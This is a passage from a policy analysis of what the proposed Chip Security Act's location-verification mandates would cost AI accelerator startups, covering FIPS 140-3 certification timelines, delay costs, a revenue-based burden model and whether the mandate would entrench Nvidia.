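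An outside operator would bring new risks. It would hold data on every designer's foreign customers, which would interest competitors and spies. If it mistakenly reported a chip as missing, the startup's next shipment might be held up while the two companies argued over whether network delays had caused the error. Commerce would need to set rules for protecting the data and correcting mistakes, and the startup would still want an engineer who could challenge a bad measurement.

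The operator could not take over the keys either. The startup would still have to provision its chips, sign its firmware, publish fingerprints and revoke certificates.

A startup's savings would depend on how the operator charged. Suppose the service cost $5 million a year and covered a million chips from ten designers. If the operator charged per chip, the fee would be $5 a year, and a startup with 500 chips abroad would pay $2,500. If the ten designers split the bill equally, the same startup would pay $500,000, or $1,000 per chip, which is twice the cost of running its own system based on IAPS's upper figure.

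## Certification and its effect on product schedules

No government or industry body appears to certify governance features on AI chips yet. One proposal, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggests a hardware-security certification whose goals range from detecting smuggled chips to making a chip less useful in a restricted region. Export controls would tighten only for less secure chips, so a startup whose accelerator was still waiting for a test could face stricter controls than it does today.

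If Commerce wanted outside testing, it would probably borrow from an existing scheme, most likely FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria or the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. review. Of these, FIPS 140-3 has by far the best public data on fees and waiting times.

### Testing a root of trust under FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption or signing. NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which issues certificates at four security levels. These security levels are unrelated to the three levels of mandate.

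A module can be a single block inside a chip. Micron, Samsung and Kioxia have all submitted security blocks from their storage products, so a startup could probably submit its root of trust without the rest of the accelerator. That would limit the work, but the certificate would not show that the accelerator's other processors run measured firmware or that its location checks work.

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), the startup hires an accredited laboratory, hands over its documents, and either sends the module to the laboratory or prepares it for testing at the startup's own site. The laboratory tests the module, and the startup corrects any faults. The laboratory then submits a report to the government reviewers, who send back comments until they are satisfied. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer, the reviewers put the application on hold. After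 180 days they can drop it, and the startup has to apply and pay again.

In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full review, depending on the security level, and $5,500 to review a new source of random numbers. It can add $3,000 or $4,000 if a review takes unusually long, which may happen with new technology or an unusually complex module, according to the manual. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that laboratories set their own fees. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total, including laboratory and consultant fees, can easily exceed $200,000 over 18 to 30 months. Because $200,000 is half the assumed annual cost of one security engineer, the time matters more to a startup than the money.

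### How long the review takes

The wait has shortened considerably in the past year. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, put the queue at about 13 to 15 months in October 2025. The programme aimed to cut it to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

The effort to shorten the review queue seems to have largely succeeded. NIST's *Modules In Process List* held 182 modules on 24 November 2026 and named 174 of them. Only 12 were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had joined in the previous month. The other four were all SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025, so the cause may lie with that company or its laboratory. ABI Research's estimate assumes a queue of nearly two years, so it probably now overstates the delay.

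Certification can be slow even when the queue is short. Reviewers were working on 72 of the named modules, one of them since July. Another 50 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, one of them since January. Archer (2026) reported in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year. Six months later, the module was still in the comment stage.

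Older cases suggest how long the review takes once it starts. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows at least 341 days on the list, 250 of them before the review began, so the review took about three months. A security engine for Amazon's Nitro cards, also tracked by sec-certs, spent 329 of its 377 days waiting for a reviewer, and its review took under two months.

A root of trust submitted now would probably receive its certificate in six to eight months, though a first-time applicant could take longer. The backlog could also return. NIST (2026) acknowledges that its reviews have historically lagged behind the number of modules and the pace of software releases, and it is exploring automation. A mandate on AI chips would add to the load, but submissions from a few accelerator designers would lengthen a list of 182 modules only slightly.

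None of the named modules comes from the five startups, Nvidia or AMD. Companies can choose not to appear, and the list leaves out finished work, so it is poor evidence of who would have a head start.

### When the firmware changes

A certificate covers the version that the laboratory tested. If the designer patches the firmware, the new version has no certificate until a laboratory retests it, though the old version keeps its own, according to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026). NIST still advises users to patch first and recertify afterwards, and it has an expedited route for security fixes.

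The review fee is $2,500 for such a fix and $5,500 for a broader update. Under the 2025 manual, a broader update that changes less than 30% of the security functions joins the same queue as new modules. Larger changes need a full submission.

An export rule that accepts only certified firmware could conflict with good security. Suppose the Californian startup finds a flaw in the boot firmware of its 500 accelerators in Malaysia and writes a patch within a week. Installing the patch would put the chips out of compliance, even though the vulnerable firmware is still compliant. Commerce would do better to let the verifier approve the new firmware's fingerprint at once and give the startup a deadline for recertifying it.

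The startup can also reduce the number of retests by keeping the certified module small. If the driver and the software that relays pings are outside the module, engineers can change them without a retest. Location checks added through a firmware update would need a retest only if they altered the module.

### Common Criteria and S.A.F.E.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, might suit governance features better than FIPS because it allows new kinds of requirements. Government or industry experts write a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for one type of product. The designer then describes its product in a security target. A licensed laboratory checks the product and its development records against the security target, and a national authority issues the certificate.

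A Common Criteria protection profile for AI accelerators could cover both attestation and location checks, but somebody would have to write it and get national authorities to accept it. Fees and waiting times vary because laboratories and national authorities set their own terms. Evaluations commonly take several months to more than a year, depending on their depth. The designer can usually keep the certificate after a minor firmware change by submitting an analysis of its effects, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

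The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, offers a lighter alternative. Data-centre operators used to audit suppliers separately and keep the results to themselves. Microsoft and Google set up S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) with the group so that a supplier could show one review to many customers. The supplier hires an approved reviewer, who examines the device and its firmware and writes a short report. These reports are available on the group's marketplace, according to the Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE*.

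Neither the group nor its reviewers seem to publish standard prices or turnaround times. There is no central government queue. The *Firmware Security Review Framework* covers all later firmware for the same device, so the startup sends an update back to a reviewer it has hired.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) stresses that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review. The review report shows only that a reviewer examined the firmware using a common method, so the Commerce Department would have to decide which findings should prevent an export.

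### Fitting certification into a chip schedule

Startups rarely publish detailed development schedules, so the schedule below is illustrative. It is for a company that builds a root of trust into a new accelerator, needs no respin, and seeks a FIPS certificate for the root of trust.

| Months from design start | Chip development | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | Design and verification, ending in tape-out | Choose a security level, hire a laboratory, write the documents |
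| 18–22 | Manufacturing and packaging | Laboratory reviews the documents and firmware source code |
| 22–26 | Tests of the first chips | Laboratory tests the random number source, algorithms and functions |
| 26–30 | Production builds up | Laboratory submits its report and the government review begins |
| 30 | Volume shipment starts | Review continues |
| 32–34 | Volume shipment continues | Certificate arrives |

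Most certification work fits alongside chip development. The tests from month 22 need real chips, partly because the random numbers come from physical noise, but the startup is testing those chips anyway. Only the government review runs past the start of volume shipment. If customers or the law require a certificate at delivery, the startup cannot sell its finished accelerators for two to four months. With the queue Lawlor described in October 2025, the certificate would have arrived around month 42, a year after the chips were ready.

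The startup cannot save time by submitting an early prototype to hold a place in the queue, because the 2025 manual requires the laboratory to submit the version the company intends to certify. If the reviewers find a placeholder, they may charge extra or take away the application's place. Since few chips are ready for production in their first version, many startups would have to wait for a respin before submitting. The respin would also delay shipment, so the gap between shipment and certificate might stay about the same.

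Under Huizenga's amendment, the first requirement would take effect no more than a year after enactment. A company with a finished chip and a sound root of trust could just about get a certificate in that time, because laboratory tests take four months and review takes six to eight. A company that had to start a new design would need nearly three years. If Commerce later required certified hardware, it would have to give about three years' notice to avoid interrupting the sales of a startup that had just begun designing a chip without it.

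### What a six-month delay would cost

A hypothetical startup has 250 employees and only one product, an accelerator that is ready to ship. It expects to sell $20 million worth a month for 30 months, until newer chips make the product obsolete, and to keep half of that as gross profit. A missing certificate then stops all sales for six months.

The startup needs $50 million to pay its staff during the wait, at the $400,000 per employee assumed earlier. It would have paid them anyway, so this is a cash requirement, not an extra loss. But a startup without $50 million in the bank would have to raise it from investors while it had no revenue.

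The eventual loss depends on whether the customers wait:

- If they all do, and the product still sells for 30 months, the startup receives the same $300 million of gross profit six months late. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, used a discount rate of 11.5% a year to price delays to medical devices. At that rate, the delay costs about $14 million. Investors in a chip startup may well want a higher return, which would raise the figure.
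- If newer chips arrive on the original date regardless, the startup loses six months of sales, or $60 million of gross profit.

The second case is probably closer to the truth, because accelerators go out of date quickly and a cloud company that needs computing power can buy it elsewhere. Even $14 million is 70 times ABI Research's figure of $200,000 for the certification itself.

The damage is smaller if only exports need a certificate. With 40% of sales abroad, the $60 million falls to $24 million, and domestic sales help pay the staff. An established company could also sell more of its previous chip, which is already certified, while it waited for the new certificate.

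### Evidence from medical devices

The figures above are invented, and nobody has measured how certification affects AI chip startups. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where Stern studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes to approve high-risk devices such as pacemakers. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports that the first company to enter a new device market spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in approval than later entrants.

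In the 2014 version, Stern used 847 approved devices in 249 product categories, all submitted between 1977 and 2007. Stern mainly compared the first device in a category with the first one submitted after the FDA had approved that initial device. Stern adjusted for the applicant, the medical specialty, the year, the applicant's previous approvals and whether the FDA had given the device priority.

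Unclear requirements seem to explain the delay better than new technology does. Among heart devices, the first in a new category took about five to seven months longer even after allowing for whether the FDA had already approved something with the same function. When the FDA published guidance on what it wanted to see for certain heart devices, their approval times fell by about six months, or 41%, compared with similar devices that had no such guidance. Only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

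Stern also found that small private firms were less often the first to enter a market. Depending on the definition, they made up 7% to 17% of first entrants and 14% to 23% of later ones. This part of the study is weaker because the difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level, on two of three definitions, and Stern did not adjust for other differences between the firms. Later work is consistent with the finding, however. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device, innovation rose most among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience.

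The comparison with AI chips holds best for a new scheme without settled test criteria. The first designer to apply would have to work out with the laboratory what counts as adequate proof of location, and later applicants could copy the answer. That designer might well be Nvidia, which already has most of the necessary hardware, and the startups would then benefit from applying later. But if the certifier decided that a wafer-sized processor needed its own category, Cerebras might be a first entrant whenever it applied.

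The 7.2-month figure should not be applied to chips. Makers of high-risk medical devices must provide clinical evidence and cannot sell in the United States without approval. FIPS reviewers, by contrast, work from published requirements, and a chip startup that needed a certificate only for export could still sell domestically. Stern's finding on guidance is more useful because it suggests that Commerce could spare the first applicants much of the delay by publishing its test criteria well before requiring certification.

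### Certificates that buyers already want

Supporters of a mandate can reply that many chip companies would seek certificates anyway. US federal agencies need validated cryptographic modules to protect sensitive information. According to NIST, since 21 September 2026 they have been able to use modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2 only in existing systems, so suppliers of new systems need certification under the current standard, FIPS 140-3. The California Department of Technology has also adopted FIPS 140-3 in its state rules. Large cloud companies have their own requirements, and Tetrel, which sells S.A.F.E. reviews, advertises them in *Open Compute Project* as a way to meet those requirements.

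The argument that startups would need certification even without a mandate is strongest for a company like Cerebras, which has government and cloud customers. If those customers want a certified root of trust, the mandate adds only the cost of testing the governance features that use it.

However, a buyer's certification requirement may not apply to the accelerator. A federal agency can encrypt its data with a certified module in the host server or network equipment, so it has little reason to require another in the chip. A private buyer can also agree to take delivery before the certificate arrives, which an export rule might not allow. For a startup that sells mainly to companies such as Jane Street, the mandate could therefore account for most of the certification cost and nearly all of any delay.

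## How the burden depends on sales

One formula can combine the costs of engineering, key management, certification and delay, and it shows how quickly the burden falls as a company sells more. The inputs are:

- F, the one-time engineering cost plus the first certification
- A, the yearly cost of managing keys and running verification
- T, the number of years the chip is on sale
- N, the number of chips sold
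- v, the extra cost of making each chip
- D, the profit lost to delay
- R, the revenue from the chip over those T years

Cost per chip = (F + A × T + D) / N + v

Share of revenue = (F + A × T + D + v × N) / R

Suppose a company spends $15 million on F and $2 million a year on A, and sells its chip for three years. If v and D are zero, the total is $21 million. That comes to $2,100 a chip if the company sells 10,000 chips, $210 if it sells 100,000 and $4.20 if it sells 5 million. The total is 42% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million over the three years and 2.1% for one that takes in $1 billion.

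The model includes A only until sales stop, but the company has to keep answering verifiers for as long as customers use the chips. Each year of that work after sales stop would add $2 million.

### Why revenue is the better yardstick

Cost per chip is misleading for a company like Cerebras that sells a few expensive machines. A company that sold 200 wafer-sized systems at $2.5 million each would take in $500 million, the same as one that sold 20,000 ordinary accelerators at $25,000 each. The $21 million compliance cost would come to $105,000 per system for the first company and $1,050 per chip for the second, but it would be 4.2% of revenue for both.

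The system price is invented. The chip price follows from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, which valued 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million in 2025. This price is consistent with the "tens of thousands of dollars each" in Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

If p is the average price of a chip, then R = p × N, and the share of revenue becomes

(F + A × T + D) / R + v / p

The first term shrinks as fixed costs spread over more sales. The second term is the same whether a company sells a thousand chips or a million at the same price.

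### The cost of each level of mandate

The official estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out most of what a chip designer would pay. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), covers the version that the House committee passed in March. It puts the cost to the private sector below $214 million a year, the threshold in a 1995 law on federal mandates. That law does not treat conditions for getting an export licence as mandates. CBO therefore counted only what companies that need no licence would spend answering Commerce's requests for information, which it expects them to have readily available. The estimate excludes the cost of security mechanisms, which could exceed $214 million a year.

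There is no official figure, so the inputs come from a few published estimates and many assumptions. Salaries are the largest assumption. The estimate here uses $400,000 a year for an engineer, including overheads, while CBO expects each of the ten extra employees that Commerce would need to cost $240,000. At CBO's rate, eight security engineers would cost $2.9 million over 18 months instead of $4.8 million. The higher rate is probably closer for a startup, because chip designers are scarce. SemiAnalysis reports that a third of the US semiconductor workforce is over 55 and that too few graduates are entering the field to replace them.

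IAPS estimates that a landmark server for pings would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, figures it calls "extremely tentative." According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical article from a Washington think tank, CSET found that a global network would need between 39 and 500 servers. Over three years, 39 servers would cost $0.3 million to $0.9 million and 500 would cost $3.8 million to $11.3 million, so IAPS's total of under $1 million holds only near the bottom of CSET's range. A startup with customers in two or three countries might manage with five servers, which would cost at most about $110,000 over three years, far less than it would spend on the engineers who run them.

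Where the chip signs its replies also affects the cost. R Street Institute reports that CSET compared three options and recommended firmware. Signing in software is the cheapest and least secure option, while signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already sold. R Street objects that a new network connection to the protected part of the chip would expose it to attack. If so, a breach could cost more than the whole location system, and the model does not include that cost.

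The table below uses these assumptions for a chip on sale for three years at $25,000:

- Inspections cost $15,000 a visit, four times a year, at between 2 and 40 foreign sites.
- Pings from a chip that already has a key take two to four engineers six months to set up. After that, the company needs one or two engineers and 5 to 39 servers.
- A level 2 mandate costs $5 million to $15 million for F and $0.8 million to $2 million a year for A. The lower F pays for eight engineers for 18 months and a $200,000 certificate.
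- A respin adds $20 million to $40 million for a set of 3-nanometre masks.
- A level 3 mandate adds to the level 2 cost between 20 engineers for 18 months and 40 engineers for four years, and raises the cost of each chip by 1% to 5% of its price.

| Mandate | Fixed and operating cost | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $1 billion revenue | Revenue at which the burden is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
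| Level 1, inspections | $0.4–7.2 million | 0.7–14% | 0.04–0.7% | $7–144 million |
| Level 1, pings with an existing key | $1.6–4.1 million | 3.3–8.2% | 0.2–0.4% | $33–82 million |
| Level 2, planned before tape-out | $7.4–21 million | 15–42% | 0.7–2.1% | $148–420 million |
| Level 2, with a respin | $27–61 million | 55–122% | 2.7–6.1% | $548 million–1.2 billion |
| Level 3 | $19–85 million | 40–175% | 2.9–13.5% | $485 million at best |

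All revenues are totals for the three years. The 5% line is somewhat arbitrary. It comes from Petrie and Aarne's guess at the cost increase that buyers would accept if a regulation required it.

The level 3 row is the least reliable. The development times come from Ansari and are for leading chip firms, while the team sizes are guesses. The extra cost per chip is also a guess, based on what buyers would tolerate, which may have little to do with what a tamper-proof enclosure costs. At the top of the range, that cost alone takes 5% of revenue, so the total can't fall below 5% at any sales volume. Lost performance could add to the total. If encrypting the links between chips took 3% of an accelerator's computing power and customers paid 3% less for it, every seller would lose another 3% of revenue.

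### When delay costs more than engineering

These figures exclude the cost of delay. Suppose sales are spread evenly over 36 months, half of revenue is gross profit, and the company never recovers missed sales. Each month of delay then costs 1/72 of planned revenue, or 1.4%, whatever the company's size. A six-month delay costs 8.3%, or $4.2 million for the company with $50 million of revenue and $83 million for the one with $1 billion.

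The smaller company should worry more about compliance, since it loses far less to the delay than the $21 million it spends on compliance in the first illustration. The larger company should worry more about the delay, which costs it about four times as much as compliance. The two costs are equal at a revenue of about $250 million.

A missing root of trust could cause a much longer wait. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip typically take two to three years, while a firmware update for a chip that already holds a key could take as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to three years in total for adding a secure device beside the chip, so that might be no quicker. If a company with 40% of its sales abroad could not export for two of the three years, it would lose gross profit equal to 13% of its planned revenue. For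 the $1 billion company, that is $133 million, over three times the cost of the most expensive masks in the table.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the $21 million illustration and changes one input at a time. It again measures delay against planned revenue, to avoid counting the lost sales twice.

| Input | Change | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $1 billion revenue |
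|---|---|---|---|
| F | $5 million to $55 million (includes a respin) | 22% to 122% | 1.1% to 6.1% |
| A | $0.8 million to $4 million a year | 35% to 54% | 1.7% to 2.7% |
| T | Two to five years, with the same yearly revenue | 57% to 30% | 2.9% to 1.5% |
| v | Zero to $1,250 a chip | 42% to 47% | 2.1% to 7.1% |
| D | No delay to six months | 42% to 50% | 2.1% to 10.4% |

Revenue affects the burden more than any other input in the table. Increasing it from $50 million to $1 billion cuts the burden by a factor of 20, while no other input changes the burden by more than a factor of about six. After revenue, the most important input for the small company is F, especially whether the company needs a respin. For the large company, it is delay, followed by the cost per chip.

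Even at $4 million, enough for ten engineers, the yearly operating cost raises the small company's burden much less than a respin does. A startup that wants to reduce its exposure should therefore settle the hardware before tape-out and decide the size of its verification team later.

A short product life increases the burden because the company has fewer years of sales in which to recover F. The increase is smaller if the company can reuse the same root of trust in its next chip, since it would not pay all of F again.

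### Compared with the cost of developing a chip

A company with $50 million of revenue could seldom pay for a leading-edge chip out of sales. The best-known cost estimates come from International Business Strategies (IBS). According to Tom's Hardware, IBS puts the cost of a 2-nanometre chip at $725 million, including about $314 million for software. The electronics supplier VBsemi lists $249 million at 7 nanometres, $449 million at 5 and $581 million at 3. It does not name its source, but its 2-nanometre figure of $724 million suggests that these estimates also come from IBS.

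The illustrative F of $15 million would be 2% of the 2-nanometre estimate and 6% of the 7-nanometre one. These percentages depend on the estimates, which there is reason to doubt. In 2018, IBS put the design cost of a 5-nanometre chip at $542.2 million, according to ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier, which is a fifth more than VBsemi's figure for the same generation. SemiAnalysis considers the widely quoted design costs much too high, though it directs the criticism at IDC and McKinsey.

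Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The IBS figure of $725 million assumes no existing designs to reuse, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* also notes. Some firms would also count software separately, which would lower the figure to $411 million and raise the $15 million's share of the total to 3.6%.

The size of the chip matters too, and published estimates don't always give it. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* notes that IBS did not specify the die's area for another of its estimates, a manufacturing cost of about $50 for one of Apple's 3-nanometre chips. The article's own estimate, which assumes a plausible area, is about $40. The problem is worse for an accelerator made of several dies. AMD's MI455X has 12 logic dies made on two manufacturing processes, according to SemiAnalysis, so an estimate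 for "a 2-nanometre chip" does not clearly apply to it.

Still, if developing an accelerator actually cost only $100 million, a planned level 2 design would add 5% to 15%. A company that could raise the $100 million could probably raise the rest. A respin would be harder to finance because it would add another $20 million to $40 million after the company had spent its development budget.

### Which companies could absorb each level

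Almost any company with a product on sale could afford level 1 inspections at a few foreign sites. A small company with many scattered customers would find them harder to afford. With $50 million of revenue and 40 sites, it would spend 14% of its revenue on inspections, and would do better with pings if its chips already held a key. IAPS notes that pings give little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so the company would still need to keep track of its stock.

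A planned level 2 design would be affordable for a company with a few hundred million dollars of revenue over the life of the chip. Cerebras would take in about $2.9 billion over three years at the rate of sales it forecasts for 2026, and even the most expensive respin case would cost about 2% of that. Etched could also afford a planned design if its $1 billion of contracts turn into sales. SambaNova and Tenstorrent do not disclose enough about their revenue to make the same calculation, but the $21 million is about 2% of what each raised in 2026.

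On the most favourable assumptions, Level 3 would require at least $485 million of revenue, plus engineers whom a startup might be unable to hire at any salary. On the less favourable assumptions, even a very large company would have to raise its prices or accept a lower profit on every chip.

For a company that has not sold anything yet, R is zero, so the cost is better measured against its cash than its revenue. If it has $100 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month, the $15 million takes three months off the time it has left to finish the chip. A six-month delay would use up another $30 million before the first customer paid.

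## Whether a mandate would strengthen the largest chip makers

A startup may be able to afford a security mandate and still become less competitive if complying costs its rivals less. If the rule cost Nvidia almost nothing but cost a new chip designer three months of cash, it could protect Nvidia's position even though nobody intended that.

### The argument for entrenchment

The argument that a mandate would strengthen the largest chip makers starts from fixed costs. In the earlier illustration, these costs took 42% of a small company's revenue and 2.1% of a large one's, so the small company has to charge more or spend less on its next chip.

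Nvidia also owns much of what a mandate would require, including protected keys and an attestation service. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to Reuters. Supporters of the Chip Security Act base their argument that compliance is cheap on this kind of hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls pings a "powerful, low-cost deterrent" when they use a chip's existing confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a hardware root of trust as part of an advanced chip's core architecture. None of this shows that pings would be cheap for a designer whose chip has no protected key.

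Incumbents can also influence the standards. The June amendment, as published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require Commerce to use stakeholder feedback to make the mechanisms scalable and consistent with "best practices". Nvidia has more experience than anyone else, and its representatives have already worked with Congressman Foster on the technical questions. Commerce would also hear from academics and security specialists, so Nvidia would not write the rule alone. But a startup with 50 employees may not be able to spare an engineer to attend months of meetings.

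Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could become the model for the rule. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips. If Commerce came to see it as the normal way to comply, startups would have to match a system that Nvidia designed around its own hardware.

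Finally, while a startup with one product waits for a respin or a certificate, its customers can buy from Nvidia. They will then write software for Nvidia's chips and may not return to the startup.

### The theory of raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that a dominant company can do better by raising its competitors' costs than by undercutting their prices. In a price war, the dominant company loses money at once and has to hope that its rivals give up first. Higher costs make the rivals sell less immediately, so the dominant company can profit even if they all survive. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a mandatory product standard, which applies to every company but "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

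In their model, a dominant company sets the price and many small rivals sell as much as they find worthwhile at that price. When the rivals' costs go up, they sell less and the price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of the rivals' supply, εₛ, is the percentage by which their supply grows.

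In a hypothetical example where σ is 80%, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side is 3.5. A rule that added $10 to Nvidia's average cost per chip would then benefit Nvidia only if it added more than $35 to its rivals' marginal cost. If Nvidia's market share were 50%, the threshold would be $20. A company that dominates the market has less to gain from such a rule because its rivals sell so little that the price barely moves when they cut back.

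The model fits AI chips imperfectly because most of the cost of a mandate is fixed. Once a startup has spent $15 million on a root of trust, making one more chip costs almost the same as before, so the startup has no reason to sell fewer. Hviid and Olczak note that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs, and their paper *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* examines fixed costs instead. Salop and Scheffman allow that a large enough rise in average cost could drive some rivals out and discourage others from entering. A chip mandate would therefore entrench Nvidia mainly by leaving it with fewer competitors.

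### What happened under other regulations

Nobody has measured the effect of a security mandate on AI chip companies, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Two of the most relevant studies concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on 25 May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. They recorded which outside companies supplied each site with services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. The sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

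Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year for the market as a whole, but they lasted longer in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Concentration there was 25.3% higher after a week and still 6.3% higher at the end of 2018. The short-run result is convincing because three quarters of the drop in supplier use came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for the longer period, and because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because nobody was being fined.

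Johnson and colleagues think that websites may have favoured large suppliers partly because these seemed legally safer. The cost model leaves out the risk that a foreign data centre would likewise choose Nvidia because it trusted Nvidia to satisfy Commerce, even if a startup's chip met the same standard. The effect would probably be slower for chips, because replacing 500 installed accelerators takes longer than deleting the few lines of code that connect a website to a supplier. The cases also differ because the GDPR limited the personal data that many of the suppliers' services depended on, whereas location checks do not stop an accelerator from running AI models.

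In the study by Johnson and colleagues, websites with few European visitors cut more suppliers than websites with many. They suspect that this is because GDPR fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site could risk a large fine for the sake of a few visitors. US export fines depend on the number of violations or the value of the transaction, which makes a small export business less risky. Still, a startup with one foreign customer might decide that the paperwork isn't worth it and leave the export market to Nvidia.

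Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared then fell by 47.2%.

These figures are probably too high. According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google had just begun its first big purge of outdated apps. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, over 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in a single day. Apple had always removed old apps. Its store lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, but it had been shrinking almost as fast before. Google's purge could explain much of what Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR.

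Their survey of 650 German developers is stronger evidence, because the developers were describing their own decisions. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but chosen not to release it. The survey reached only developers who were still in business in October 2019, so it may understate the effect.

Most apps cost very little to develop compared with an accelerator. An app that earns almost nothing may not be worth a day of legal work, while a company that has raised $100 million to build a chip would not abandon it so easily. But Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the higher costs also deterred some that would have. The same is probably true of chip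 companies. Etched, for example, had no product to sell in 2024, and two years later investors valued it at $21 billion.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that the share of wages spent on complying with regulation in general was highest at companies with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at the largest. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then matched the scores to wage records from a survey of about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. They estimated that the average company spent 1.3% to 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it.

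Trebbi and colleagues found two reasons for this pattern. Many rules exempt small companies, so the burden grows as a company loses its exemptions. But beyond about 500 employees, companies save money by giving the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that inspectors treat small companies more leniently.

The first reason would not apply to AI chips under the June amendment, which does not exempt small companies. The 18% difference between medium-sized and large companies is also a poor guide, because the study does not separately measure the cost of setting up a compliance system and leaves out profits lost to regulatory risk. A chip designer without a root of trust would face mainly set-up costs and delay. The study is more relevant to ongoing work, such as keeping records and answering regulators, where it suggests Nvidia would have a modest advantage.

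### Barriers that already exist

Nvidia became dominant without any mandate, which is the strongest reason to doubt the entrenchment argument. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A startup has to persuade customers to rewrite that software, or write its own tools that make rewriting unnecessary. By International Business Strategies' estimate, the software for a 2-nanometre chip costs roughly 20 times the $15 million assumed for a root of trust and its certificate.

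A startup also has to compete for supplies. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that most leading accelerators use, and TSMC makes most of the accelerators. Nvidia can place much larger orders than a startup and commit to them earlier. Some startups have designed chips to avoid competing for this memory. Cerebras, for example, keeps much of a model's data in memory on the wafer, but it still depends on TSMC to make the wafer.

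These barriers probably matter more than a level 1 mandate would, but they could make a level 2 mandate worse for startups. A startup that postponed its tape-out to add a root of trust might have to give up its reserved factory capacity and wait for another opening.

Consolidation has happened without a mandate, as Nvidia's deal with Groq shows. SambaNova, Etched and Tenstorrent all raised large sums after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which suggests that the prospect of a mandate has not deterred investors. This evidence is weak, because investors may have doubted that the bill would pass or assumed that inspections would be enough. It is also a poor guide to the prospects of designers that are still looking for their first investors.

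A level 1 rule that accepts inspections seems unlikely to change who dominates the market. It is much more plausible that a level 2 rule introduced with little notice would entrench the largest chip makers, and companies still designing their first chip would be most at risk.

### Why Nvidia's trade association opposed the bill

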